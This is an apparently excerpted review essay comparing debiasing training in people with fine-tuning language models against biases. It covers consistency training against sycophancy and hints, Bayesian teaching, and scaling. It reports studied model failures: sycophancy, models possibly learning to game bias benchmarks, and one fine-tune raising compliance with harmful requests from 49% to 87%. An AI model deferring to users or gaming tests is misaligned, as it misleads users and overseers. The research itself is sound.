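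The first experiment also tested transfer by measuring confirmation bias with six kinds of problem, only three of which the game taught. One of the taught kinds asks how a baker who used honey, margarine and brown flour in a cake can find out whether the honey made it turn out well. (She should bake it again with sugar instead of honey and change nothing else.) Right after the game, the effect size was 0.78 on the taught kinds and 0.79 on the untaught ones. Eight weeks later it was 0.24 and 0.65. Adjusted for people's first scores, the results slightly favored the taught kinds right after the game and neither group at follow-up. The training therefore carried over to kinds of problem the game hadn't taught.

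Neither experiment had an untrained group, so some of the improvement may come from taking the test repeatedly. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, describe another study in which people who watched a video unrelated to bias were less biased eight weeks later than right after watching it. This improvement was smaller than the improvement from the training games, so practice on the tests probably explains only part of the results.

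Korteling and colleagues also call the anchoring results meaningless because people's answers to the different anchoring questions were too inconsistent. That is too harsh, since noise from inconsistent answers wouldn't by itself make average scores fall after both the game and the video. But the inconsistency makes it hard to say what improved.

### A business case with no reminder

People who take a bias test after bias training have good reason to watch for bias. Daniel Kahneman thought this was the main problem with training. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* quotes him saying in 2018 that long training might at best cue people to reason, but "unfortunately, the world doesn't provide cues."

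In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) removed the cue linking the test to the training. They offered the missing-neighbor game to graduate business students in Paris, who signed up for sessions over 20 days. The students also solved a business case in a regular class. The syllabus didn't mention the case, different staff ran it, and nobody connected it with the game. Some students happened to play before the case and others were due to play after it, so the researchers could compare 182 trained students with 108 untrained ones.

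Each student had to decide whether a car-racing team should race and risk an expensive engine failure, or withdraw at a guaranteed cost. The researchers adapted the case from one based on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. The story and the payoffs favored racing. The data showed that the engine was almost certain to fail at that day's low temperature, but students could see this only by comparing a graph of past failures with a graph of races without failures, which used a different scale.

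In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, 72.2% of untrained students chose to race, compared with 58.8% of trained ones. The difference is 13.4 percentage points, or 19% of the untrained rate. The abstract on the journal's website also gives 19%, but the article's text gives 29%, which doesn't match its own figures. Among students trained 43 to 52 days earlier, 63.2% chose to race, compared with 56.8% of those trained more recently. That gap could be due to chance, but the first group had only 57 people, so the study couldn't rule out some fading of the effect.

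Students chose their own sessions, so better decision-makers may have signed up for earlier ones. The trained students scored slightly higher on a short test of whether people reflect on answers that seem obvious, but the effect remained after adjusting for those scores and for grades. It was also at least as large among the 50 students who had played the training game within a day of the case, before or after. Half of the trained students in that group chose to race, compared with 85.7% of the untrained ones.

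It is less clear what the training changed. Trained students wrote fewer arguments for racing than untrained students did, 1.45 on average compared with 2.07, but not significantly more against it. They also gave temperature no more attention in their written answers, even though it was the key to the case. They may only have become less willing to argue for the attractive option. Sellier and colleagues considered whether training just made people cautious. They found that trained students were less confident in their decisions, but this didn't account for the effect. A better check would be a second case in which racing was the right choice. If trained students withdrew more often there too, the training would have taught them caution rather than better reasoning.

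### Training by analogy

Aczel and colleagues got a less encouraging result. They tried to teach people to recognize the same error in different stories, using a method that had worked in negotiation training. In an earlier study they cite, management students who compared cases were nearly three times as likely to apply a bargaining principle as students who only read the cases.

The researchers divided 154 Hungarian university students into two trained groups and an untrained one. In a three-hour session, people in the trained groups compared stories that contained the same bias and worked out what they had in common. They then recalled or imagined situations where they might make that error, and planned how to avoid it. Each trained group learned about some of the ten biases this way and about the others through an ordinary presentation, so that the researchers could compare the two methods.

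Four weeks later, the researchers tested nine of the biases. Training by analogy improved only a combined score for four statistical errors: base-rate neglect, trusting small samples too much, misjudging whether two things are related, and forgetting that an extreme result is usually followed by a more ordinary one. People trained this way scored higher than the untrained group, but not significantly higher than those who had heard the presentation. Neither method detectably reduced framing effects, anchoring, overconfidence, the sunk-cost fallacy or outcome bias, which is judging a decision by how it turned out.

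The training may still have helped with those five biases, because the test had only one question for each and each group had only about 50 people. The study could easily have missed a rise in correct answers from 50% to 60%. There was also more room for improvement on the statistical errors. Before the training, only 16% of people answered the small-sample question correctly, compared with 64% for the anchoring question.

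### What counts as transfer

Korteling and colleagues reviewed the research up to 2021. They found 52 papers, 12 of which met their conditions. All 12 measured retention after at least two weeks, but only the Paris study measured what the reviewers accepted as transfer. They concluded that there wasn't enough evidence that debiasing training substantially helps people make better decisions in real life.

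That verdict depends heavily on the reviewers' definition of transfer. To count, a study had to measure people's behavior without their knowledge, under realistic conditions, on a different kind of problem in a different domain. Answers to test questions didn't count, however unfamiliar the questions were, and the reviewers excluded six papers for measuring only near transfer. On this definition, the detective-game experiment's results on untaught problems are not evidence of transfer. The reviewers also left out Fong and Nisbett's 1991 study because it aimed to improve reasoning in general rather than reduce a named bias.

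This strictness is reasonable because people who need debiasing in real life won't be taking a test. But the review mainly shows that researchers had rarely looked for far transfer, not that they had looked and failed to find it. The reviewers also misread the one result they had. They reported that about 19% of the Paris students showed transfer and called this too few to be substantial, but 19% is the relative drop in the share who chose to race. About 13 in every 100 trained students seem to have decided differently because of the training, and 59 in 100 still made the worse choice. That is a modest effect for a game that took about an hour and a half.

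The evidence on retention is stronger but narrow. Eleven of the 12 papers tested games or videos, most of them from the same US intelligence program and aimed at the same six biases. Games usually did better than videos, and in three of the four studies that Korteling and colleagues highlight on this point, playing twice reduced bias more than playing once. In one experiment, though, two games beat a related video right after training, but neither did 12 weeks later. In another study, no form of training reduced bias blind spot, although a similar game had done so before.

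### Knowing a rule but not seeing where it fits

To use a rule on a new problem, a person has to remember it, notice that it applies, match its parts to the parts of the problem, and trust the result over her first impression. Many trained people seem to fail to notice that the rule applies.

Even untrained people use the law of large numbers when a problem makes its relevance obvious. In an earlier study that Fong and colleagues describe, the great majority gave statistical answers to problems about lotteries and similar random events. Just over half did so for sports and academic results, and about a quarter for personal judgments. One of the personal problems asked whether to choose a college course based on one visit to each class or on ratings from last term's students. Like Keith's problem, it involves a small sample and a large one, but a class visit doesn't look like a sample.

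Logic problems show the same pattern. Suppose four cards show A, B, 4 and 7, and you have to check the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 4 on the other. You need to turn over the A and the 7, because an A on the back of the 7 would break the rule. People often get this wrong, but they have little trouble checking whether every sealed envelope carries a 50-lire stamp, which calls for the same reasoning.

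Many psychologists concluded from such results that people have no general rule of logic, only separate rules for familiar situations. On this view, people fail because they lack a general rule, not because they don't recognize where it fits. The gumball lesson counts against this view, at least for statistics, because people applied an abstract lesson to problems that had nothing to do with gumballs. A study that Aczel and colleagues cite suggests something in between. Researchers taught people a general rule about obligations, that if a condition is met, a certain action must follow. This improved their answers to the card problem, but only in versions where they could use the rule.

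Failure to recognize the problem would also explain why transfer fades. Right after a lesson, people can recall the rule on almost any problem, but two weeks later something in the problem has to remind them of it. According to Aczel and colleagues, people attend mostly to the surface details of the examples they learn from, and later apply the rule to problems that share those details. Someone who learned about sample size from baseball would then remember it when reading about a batting average, but not about a restaurant with three reviews.

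Korteling and colleagues argue, as Fischhoff did about hindsight bias, that people can't discard information once they have taken it in, so some biases may persist even when people recognize them. This may be why training by analogy reduced statistical errors, where people often didn't know the rule, but had no detectable effect on anchoring. In a master's thesis, Truong (2022) found that using Venn diagrams to teach people to avoid the conjunction fallacy transferred successfully, even when the purpose of the training was hidden from them.

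### Predictions for any trained reasoner

If trained reasoners fail mainly because they don't recognize the problem, a reminder should help them more than it helps untrained ones. Suppose training raises the share of correct answers from 30% to 70% on problems like the practiced ones, but only to 40% on problems from a new field. Suppose also that adding the sentence "Consider the size of each sample" raises the trained group's score in the new field to 65%, and the untrained group's from 30% to 35%. In that case, the trained group knew the rule but didn't see where it applied. If the reminder had instead raised both groups' scores by five points, the better explanation would be that the training never taught a rule people could use in the new field.

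Varied examples should also help more than extra practice on the same kind of problem. In research on learning by analogy, comparing cases seemed to work better when the cases were less alike. Someone who has practiced resisting anchoring only on house prices may learn to distrust house prices rather than anchors in general. The same should hold for a language model fine-tuned on a narrow set of problems.

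A reasoner that has learned to connect a rule with certain surface details is also likely to make the opposite error, applying the rule when those details are present but the rule doesn't fit. Fong and colleagues included three problems with large but badly biased samples to catch this error. Someone who had learned only that large samples are trustworthy would accept a survey of 10,000 gym members as a guide to how much the whole country exercises.

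## Does retraining a model's weights succeed where training people falls short?

Debiasing training usually gives a person an hour or so of practice, and there is little evidence that it helps with errors unlike the practiced ones. A developer can fine-tune a language model on thousands of examples, which changes the weights used for every later answer. This has worked better than training people in one respect, because models trained to resist one kind of misleading hint have also become less susceptible to several others. But the improvement has been small or absent for some biases, especially those that don't come from a hint, and some of the improvement that did occur may come from learning what the tests look like.

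### Training a model to ignore a hint

In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), Chua, Rees and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to ignore a user's opinion about the answer to a multiple-choice question. They first asked the model the question without any hint and kept its reasoning and answer. Then they added a sentence suggesting that a randomly chosen option was correct, and fine-tuned the model to give its original response anyway. Because the suggestion was sometimes right, the model couldn't do well in training by always rejecting it.

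This method, called consistency training, doesn't require anyone to know the right answers. In the marketing-budget example, where the model's average answer was 40% without an anchor, a developer would pair the anchored questions with the model's own unanchored answers and fine-tune it on those pairs. If the training worked, anchors would no longer change the model's answers. But if the best share for social media were really 25%, the model would still answer 40%, because the training only makes its answers consistent. The method also requires a version of each question that doesn't trigger the bias. A developer can delete an anchor, but base-rate neglect isn't caused by a sentence that can be deleted.

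### New questions with the trained bias

The easiest test is whether the model resists the same kind of hint on new questions. Chua and colleagues tested this on sets of questions they had kept out of the training. Before training, the model picked a particular wrong answer 23 percentage points more often when a user suggested it than when the prompt contained no hint. After training, the difference was 3 points, a reduction of 86%.

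Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) repeated this on newer models in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. They trained four models from Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 families, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode off. After training, the models gave in less often to wrong suggestions on a broad knowledge test, and their accuracy on the plain questions didn't fall.

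Irpan and colleagues also tried training the model's activations instead of its words. This version penalizes the squared difference between the model's activations on the hinted question and those it originally computed for the plain one, over the text the two questions share. It reduced sycophancy about as much as training on the answers did.

### Biases outside the training

Chua and colleagues also tested their model on eight biases it had not been trained on. The control in the table is a copy of the model fine-tuned on a similar amount of its own answers to plain questions. Most rows show the rise, in percentage points, in how often the model gave a particular wrong answer. The "Are you sure?" row shows how often it abandoned a correct answer, and the last row shows how often its choice between two answers changed when their order was swapped.

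| What could mislead the model | Before | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (the trained bias) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Conversation shows the model already giving a wrong answer | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Worked example gives a wrong answer to the same question | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Prompt includes an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
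| Black square marks the right answers in examples, then a wrong one | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Bets turn out as the odds suggest in examples, then one doesn't | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Prompt adds an irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Two answers appear in a certain order | 51 | 48 | 49 |

Across the eight untrained biases, the average fell from 43 to 27, which Chua and colleagues report as a 37% reduction. But the control fell to 38 without any training against bias, so a fairer estimate of the effect is the drop from 38 to 27, or about 29%. This is still notable because the training more than halved the influence of a pattern of black squares, which has little in common with a user's opinion.

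The model seems to have learned to disregard certain additions to a question, which is narrower than learning to reason consistently. Training did not reduce order bias, and Chua and colleagues suspect this is because the prompt contains no biasing text to ignore. Training also did little to stop a written argument for a wrong answer from swaying the model, perhaps because the model copies faulty steps from the argument. When the researchers reworded each question ten ways, the trained model's answers varied as much as the control's and slightly more than the original model's.

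Training on varied wordings worked better than training on one, as research on analogies in people would lead us to expect. When Chua and colleagues used 64 paraphrases of the user's suggestion, training reduced biases it had not covered by 37%. With only one wording, it reduced them by 20%.

Newer tests show larger reductions. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained five open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. One of their methods trains a model to keep its attention, the weight it gives each earlier word, the same for the plain and hinted questions. Another matches activations in a different part of the network. On biases left out of the training, the attention method cut the average bias to 1.9% of its original level, and the activation method cut it to 19%. Both did much better than Chua and colleagues' method.

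There are two reasons to be cautious about these figures. The score is one rate minus another, so it can go below zero if a model starts avoiding the hinted answer. Overcorrection on some questions could then cancel out remaining bias on others. More importantly, none of the methods that Gautam and colleagues tried improved results on a different sycophancy test, developed by Anthropic. A model that had really stopped deferring to users should have improved on both tests.

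Gautam and colleagues also tested whether training Gemma 3 27B against one fault affected quite different ones. A version trained to refuse disguised harmful requests became less sycophantic, with bias at 42% of its original level. They suggest that resisting misleading context is a shared skill. But this version complied with harmful requests about as often as before (51% of the time, compared with 49% before training), so it is unclear what skill could have carried over.

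### Teaching a model to update its beliefs

To correct a model's errors of probability, a developer needs a source of correct reasoning for the model to copy. Linlu Qiu and colleagues (2026) used a program that applies Bayes' rule, a method which they call Bayesian teaching. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) describes their task as recommending flights to a user whose tastes are unknown. In each of five rounds, the assistant picks one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. The flights differ in price, duration, departure time and number of stops. If the user passes up a cheap flight with two stops for an expensive direct one, the program lowers the probability that price matters most to her.

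Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Gemma 2 9B on the program's recommendations, including those that turned out wrong, and another copy on the flights users wanted. When Tsvilodub and colleagues tested both copies on new users, the first agreed with the program 84% of the time and the second 69%. The original model agreed about a third of the time, the rate expected from guessing.

A model can learn more from a teacher's guesses than from the right answers, probably because the right answer in an early round depends on tastes the user hasn't yet revealed, so the model can't learn to infer it from the evidence. The program's guess always follows from the evidence. However, the comparison favors the first copy because the test scores agreement with the program that copy learned to imitate. A higher score therefore doesn't show that it predicted users' choices more often.

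Tsvilodub and colleagues then looked for signs that the training had changed more than the model's answers. They could read estimates of the user's tastes from the activations of both trained copies, more accurately from the first. When they replaced those estimates with others, the first copy changed or kept its recommendation as Bayes' rule required in 77% of cases. The second copy did so in 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect, so the effect depended on the content of the new estimates.

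The researchers also put each copy's internal estimates into the exact formula for choosing a flight. Agreement with the program rose by only 2 points for the first copy but by 9 for the second, so the second copy's estimates contained useful information that its own choices didn't reflect. Bayesian teaching seems to have taught the model both to form better estimates and to act on them. But all this evidence comes from flight recommendations, and Tsvilodub and colleagues leave other Bayesian tasks to future work.

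### Better probabilities without better decisions

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separated probability estimates from decisions. They trained Qwen3-8B with rewards on three kinds of problem: tables of data, hailstorm forecasts and doctors' notes. Each problem has a known correct probability, and each decision has stated penalties. Suppose the penalty is 2 for a needless hail warning and 8 for a missed storm. If the chance of hail is 30%, the average penalty is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 for warning and 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 for staying silent, so the model should warn even though hail is unlikely.

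When Sun and colleagues rewarded a model for accurate probabilities, its probabilities became more accurate, but the decisions it made in a separate conversation improved much less. Rewarding good decisions improved the decisions but hardly improved the probabilities, and the improvement in decisions was smaller when the model had to state a probability first. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to go straight from the evidence to a decision. Similarly, Morewedge and colleagues found that people who were better at recognizing biases weren't always better at avoiding them.

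Splitting the training examples evenly between the two skills improved both, whether or not the model had to state a probability first. Another method trained the model to state a probability and then act on it in the same conversation. This worked well when the test used the same two steps, but less well when the model had to give only the decision.

Some of the gains carried over. A model trained on only some balances of costs also made better decisions with balances it had not been trained on. On the doctors' notes, training with two choices still helped when the researchers added a third choice, which was to defer the decision. In both cases the decisions were new but the kind of evidence was the same, so the gains count as near transfer. Sun and colleagues did not test whether training a model on hailstorms improves its decisions about patients, and they recommend this kind of test for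 future work.

### Five human practices against prejudice

The most direct attempt to borrow from human training is Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*. It concerns stereotypes about social groups, not errors of probability. Raj and colleagues took five practices from a program that the psychologist Patricia Devine and others tested on people in 2012, and wrote each as three steps:

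| Practice | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Stereotype replacement | Notice the stereotype, consider why it may be wrong, and replace it |
| Counter-stereotypical imaging | Imagine in detail someone who doesn't fit the stereotype |
| Individuation | Look for facts about the person instead of the group |
| Perspective taking | Imagine the situation from the person's point of view |
| Positive contact | Recall a good experience with a member of the group |

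The researchers taught the practices to Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.5 27B in three ways. They put worked examples in the prompt, fine-tuned the models on such examples, or had each model revise its own first answer using one of the practices. They also combined these methods and compared them with 11 existing ones on five tests of social bias.

Guided revision, alone and combined with fine-tuning, took the top two places in the average ranking for every model. Fine-tuning alone brought only modest gains. None of these methods consistently reduced accuracy on reasoning questions, whereas some rival methods that reduced bias by a similar amount lowered it sharply. Retraining therefore helped, but most of the improvement came from guided revision, which can work without changing the weights.

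Raj and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples about gender alone and tested it on other categories, such as religion and age. In the best of several results, bias on these unseen categories fell by 14.8% of its original level, according to the paper's abstract and detailed results, or by 14.8 percentage points, according to its introduction. If a bias score started at 20, the percentage drop would leave about 17 and the percentage-point drop about 5.

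The practices may also work in models for different reasons than they do in people. In positive contact, a person remembers a good experience with a member of the group. A model has no such memory, so it makes up a meeting. Yet this practice was among the most effective, and all five gave similar results. They may help because they all involve looking for a stereotype and writing something that contradicts it.

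### Dosage and forgetting

The most obvious advantage of training a model is the amount of practice it can get. Chua and colleagues used 10,000 examples of hinted questions, far more than anyone could work through in a session. But they got nearly the same reduction in untrained biases with 2,000 such examples in a training set of 100,000. Raj and colleagues fine-tuned on only 500 debiasing examples, which may be one reason their gains from training alone were modest.

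Models also don't forget their training with time, because their tendencies stay the same as long as their weights do. Researchers have to retest people weeks later to see how much of the training remains, but a delayed test of a model with the same weights would add nothing.

A model can also lose the effects of its training when developers fine-tune it again for another purpose, as they often do. In one experiment, Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B to stay calm when a user kept rejecting its answers. The model became calmer, but it also complied with harmful requests 87% of the time, up from 49%, so the new training had weakened a restraint from earlier training. A debiased model might lose its resistance to hints in the same way. A retention test for models should therefore measure bias before and after fine-tuning on something unrelated.

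Developers also replace their models, and a new model doesn't inherit the old one's training. They could reuse the old training answers, but when Irpan and colleagues fine-tuned newer models on answers written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, the models nearly always did worse on both sycophancy and general knowledge than when each trained on its own answers. Developers therefore have to generate the training answers again with each new model.

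### Side effects and controls

An hour of training against confirmation bias is unlikely to make a person worse at arithmetic, but fine-tuning can damage skills unrelated to the bias because it changes weights that the model uses for everything. After Chua and colleagues' training, accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 62.9% to 61.5%. The control's accuracy fell to 61.1%, so the loss seems to come from fine-tuning in general rather than from what the model was taught about hints.

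A second side effect looks more like overcorrection. Accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistake, such as copying a misspelled sentence exactly. A model that has learned to ignore users' mistakes may do so even when the task is to reproduce them.

The effects of training are easier to measure in models than in people. An experimenter can start with identical copies of a model, train each one differently, and attribute any differences between them to the training. No human study can do this, and some studies of debiasing training in people had no untrained group at all. In Chua and colleagues' study, the improvement on untrained biases would have looked about a quarter larger without the control copy.

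Training includes some randomness, such as the order of the examples, so identical copies of a model trained on the same examples turn out differently. Chua and colleagues therefore averaged their results over eight training runs. If a developer trains only one model and finds less bias, the improvement may be due to chance.

### Where the bias comes from

Researchers can examine an open model's training data and repeat the later stages of training with different data, whereas a psychologist can't review everything a person has read or repeat their upbringing. Doing so with a model could show whether a bias comes from pretraining or from fine-tuning, which matters for choosing a remedy.

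*Instructed to Bias* (Itay Itzhak and others, 2024) found that models fine-tuned to follow instructions often showed stronger biases than the same models before that step, which suggested that fine-tuning was the cause. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky later fine-tuned two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, three times on their own instruction data and three times on each other's. They then measured 32 biases in all the resulting models.

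Models that shared a pretrained base had more similar bias scores than models that shared instruction data, which suggests that the instruction data was not the main cause of the biases. On a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how well models fit into groups, grouping them by base scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data scored 0.028, and grouping at random scored 0.014. Even 0.104 is low, so the groups overlapped a lot. But the same pattern appeared in models built on Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

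The two papers are compatible if pretraining determines which biases a model tends toward and fine-tuning brings them out. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, T5's belief-bias score rose from −0.03 before fine-tuning to 0.50 after, while OLMo's fell from 0.04 to −0.32. The near-zero scores before fine-tuning don't prove that the models were free of bias, because a model that answers erratically also scores near zero. The base models also differ in both design and pretraining data, so we can't tell from this experiment what in the data causes a bias.

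If a bias comes from fine-tuning, developers can remove it by changing the fine-tuning examples or rewards. Sycophancy may be one such bias, since Irpan and colleagues cite research in which it grew with instruction training. If a bias comes from pretraining, replacing one general instruction dataset with another will probably do little. Itzhak and colleagues suggest finding and excluding the harmful training text, or tracking or penalizing biases during pretraining. All of these would be expensive, because pretraining is the largest phase of training.

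Later training may still fix a bias that started in pretraining. Itzhak and colleagues used general instructions that weren't designed to reduce these biases. Targeted training can do more, as consistency training has shown with hints. But if it only hides a tendency from pretraining, further fine-tuning might bring that tendency out again, so where a bias comes from could affect how long the fix lasts.

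### Learning the test instead of the lesson

The main argument against all these successes is that the training may have coached the models for the tests. A student who practices an exam's question format can raise her score without understanding the subject any better. A model might likewise learn to recognize a bias test, or adopt a style of answer that scores well on it, such as ignoring every opinion in the prompt.

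There is some evidence for this. The model that Sun and colleagues trained to state a probability and then act on it did worse when the test skipped the first step. Gautam and colleagues almost eliminated bias on one set of tests but did not reduce it on Anthropic's. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that their models may only have become better at producing answers that suit the benchmarks. In the tests behind Chua and colleagues' main average, the hints always point to a wrong answer, so a model that rejected every hint would get an excellent score. A fair test would also include correct hints.

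Coaching can't explain all of these results, though. Chua and colleagues' random suggestions gave the model no reason to reject every hint, and it improved on the black squares, which it had never seen in training. The researchers also read hundreds of its biased answers to check whether the reasoning was coherent. On one set of questions, the share of responses that argued coherently for the wrong answer favored by the prompt fell from 27.2% before training to 15.1% afterward, so the training reduced even biased reasoning that a reader would find hard to spot. Tsvilodub and colleagues' experiments provide stronger evidence. Changing the model's internal estimates changed its recommendations roughly as Bayes' rule requires, which wouldn't happen if the model had only learned the style of good answers.

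So retraining can work, and in Chua and colleagues' tests its effects carried over to unfamiliar hints more clearly than the effects of most training have in people. But nearly all of those tests put a misleading cue into a multiple-choice question, and none asked for a numerical estimate after presenting an arbitrary number. The evidence would be more convincing if a model trained only to ignore users' opinions also resisted an anchor halfway through a long budget report, while still using the report's relevant figures.

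## Are more capable reasoners less biased?

Biases might shrink even without retraining that targets them, as developers make each new model more capable in general with more weights, more training data and longer written reasoning. Research on people gives some reason to doubt this, because people who score well on intelligence tests show many biases about as strongly as everyone else.

### Ability and bias in people

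In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, Stanovich and West (2008) found across seven studies that many biases did not correlate with cognitive ability, including anchoring, framing, base-rate neglect, the conjunction fallacy and the sunk-cost effect. However, Soll and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that overconfidence and hindsight bias do vary with ability.

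These results depend on the design of the experiment. Stanovich and West (2014) report in *What intelligence tests miss* that framing, anchoring and base-rate neglect are largely independent of intelligence when each person sees only one version of a problem. Suppose researchers tell some students that an operation has a 90% survival rate and others that it has a 10% death rate. Among students with high test scores, 80% might accept the operation with the first wording and 60% with the second, compared with 75% and 55% of students with lower scores. The wording shifts both groups by 20 points, so ability makes no difference to the size of the framing effect.

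If every student had answered both versions, the more able ones might have noticed that the two rates mean the same thing and given the same answer twice. The framing effect would then have seemed to shrink with ability. But outside the laboratory, a patient usually hears only one wording. Most tests on models resemble the design in which each student sees one version, because each version goes into a fresh conversation.

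Intelligence helps somewhat with probabilistic and scientific reasoning, for which Stanovich and West give correlations of roughly 0.20 to 0.35. If intelligence and reasoning scores both follow bell curves, someone of above-average intelligence has about a 56% to 61% chance of being an above-average reasoner, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Burgoyne (2021) also notes, in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, that scores on tests of rationality and of the ability to solve new problems correlate positively.

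The evidence on anchoring is mixed. According to *It's education, not gender*, Stanovich and West found no link between anchoring and scores on the SAT, a US university entrance test. Another team found that people who reflect before answering are less prone to several biases but not to anchoring. A third team agreed about reflection but found less anchoring among people who did well on a different measure of ability.

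Much of this research used university students, who differ less in ability than people in general, and a narrow range of ability lowers its correlation with bias. Stanovich and West say that large gaps between intelligence and rationality remain after correcting for this. Language models differ far more in ability than students do, since the smallest often fail to understand the question, so a pattern found among students may not hold across models.

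### Knowing, noticing and overriding

*Преодолевая экономию когнитивной обработки* (Stanovich, 2020), a Russian translation of his 2016 chapter *Overcoming Miserly Processing*, classifies errors by what went wrong in the reasoning. To answer correctly, a person has to know the relevant rule, notice that it applies, and override the first answer that came to mind. These requirements are connected, because someone who has never learned about base rates has no reason to doubt her first answer.

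Pennycook (2015) argues that people can fail either by not detecting a conflict or by detecting it and not overriding their first answer. According to Thompson (2018), overriding requires people to hold back the first answer, see the problem another way, and carry out the logic or arithmetic, and they must also be willing to do all this. Intelligence should help most with the arithmetic. It may do little to reduce framing effects when people see only one version of a problem, because nothing they see signals a conflict.

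Stanovich and West describe a virus that infects 1 person in 1,000. A test always detects it but also gives a positive result for 5% of uninfected people. People most often answer that a randomly chosen person who tests positive has a 95% chance of being infected. But among 1,000 people, one is infected and about 50 others test positive, so the chance is about 1 in 51, or 2%.

A model might write out Bayes' rule correctly for this problem and then conclude that the person is 95% likely to be infected because the test is wrong only 5% of the time. Writing out the formula makes the right calculation more likely, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will use the formula to get its final number.

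An experimenter can tell the possible failures apart. If the model can't give the formula when she asks for it alone, it lacks the rule. If it can, but answers 95% on the virus problem without writing the formula out, she can add "Take into account how rare the virus is." An answer of 2% would then show that the model could use the rule but had failed to apply it. If the model writes the formula and still answers 95%, the failure comes later, in the calculation or in the step from the calculation to the answer.

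Knipper and colleagues give a real example that looks similar, though it doesn't involve Bayes' rule. They asked Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, whether a photographer was more likely to be a casually dressed man, a formally dressed one, or either. The model wrote that clothing and profession had no definitive link, then chose the casually dressed man. They count this as bias, but the guess may be reasonable, as with the therapist in dress pants, so the caveat and the answer don't really conflict.

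### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

As early language models grew, they more often gave intuitive but wrong answers, while later models almost never did. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) wrote 150 puzzles modeled on the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions invite a quick wrong answer. In one, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The camera seems to cost 40 cents but actually costs 20 cents. The researchers gave the puzzles to OpenAI's models and to 455 people. The last column covers all answers not counted in the other two.

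| | Right answer | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3 curie | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3 davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

Models smaller than curie gave the tempting answer less than 5% of the time, but only because they rarely understood the puzzle. One replied "a lot" when asked for a number of days. A model has to partly understand a question before the tempting answer can mislead it, so a low bias score doesn't show that a very weak model reasons well.

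The two ChatGPT models usually wrote out their reasoning, while the older models answered in a phrase or a sentence. To test whether this mattered, Hagendorff and colleagues told davinci-003 to use algebra. Its share of tempting but wrong answers fell from 80% to 29%, but its share of right answers rose only from 5% to 28%, because it often chose a poor method or made mistakes. They then told the ChatGPT models to answer as briefly as possible. GPT-3.5 did about as well as before, and GPT-4 still got 88% right.

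### Larger models

Knipper and colleagues tested models of many sizes on eight biases and found that larger ones were generally less biased, with smaller gains above 32 billion weights. They state in one place that models above this size reduce bias in 39.5% of cases, and in another that these models reduce it by up to 39.5%. Their scores for individual models are easier to interpret, so the next table uses them to show how often four sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, gave the biased answer.

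| Bias | 0.5 billion weights | 7 billion | 32 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | 36% | 20% | 5% | 2% |
| Confirmation | 60% | 5% | 8% | 9% |
| Anchoring | 44% | 42% | 28% | 24% |
| Framing | 70% | 64% | 40% | 44% |
| Reading good or bad into an ambiguous event | 79% | 49% | 29% | 36% |
| Blaming character instead of the situation | 54% | 40% | 42% | 33% |
| Avoiding risk when a loss is possible | 59% | 38% | 34% | 37% |
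| Representativeness | 57% | 53% | 60% | 60% |

Only representativeness failed to improve with size, perhaps partly because of questions like the one about the photographer.

In other model families, anchoring rose and then fell as the models got larger. Meta's Llama models gave the anchored answer 36% of the time with 1 billion weights, 46% with 8 billion and 34% with 70 billion. The scoring may explain the initial rise. Knipper and colleagues counted every answer that wasn't biased as resistant, so the smallest models got credit for irrelevant replies.

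More detailed prompts reduced most biases. Some of these prompts told the models to weigh each option and be objective, which may work like the reminder in the virus problem. Availability bias fell from 28% with the shortest prompts to 13% with more detailed ones. But the tendency to blame a person's character rose from 33% to 48%, perhaps because the extra detail drew attention to the person.

### Models that reason at length

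Knipper and colleagues also report that reasoning models resist framing better than other models of the same size, but show no comparable gain on other biases. Their study included Qwen and Llama models fine-tuned on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, so these reasoning versions can be compared with the ordinary models. Each cell below gives the share of biased answers, first for the ordinary model and then for the reasoning version.

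| Model | Anchoring | Framing | Representativeness | All eight biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion weights | 46% → 45% | 59% → 30% | 59% → 64% | 39% → 37% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 30% → 31% | 64% → 17% | 61% → 51% | 34% → 29% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 28% → 27% | 40% → 14% | 60% → 49% | 31% → 22% |
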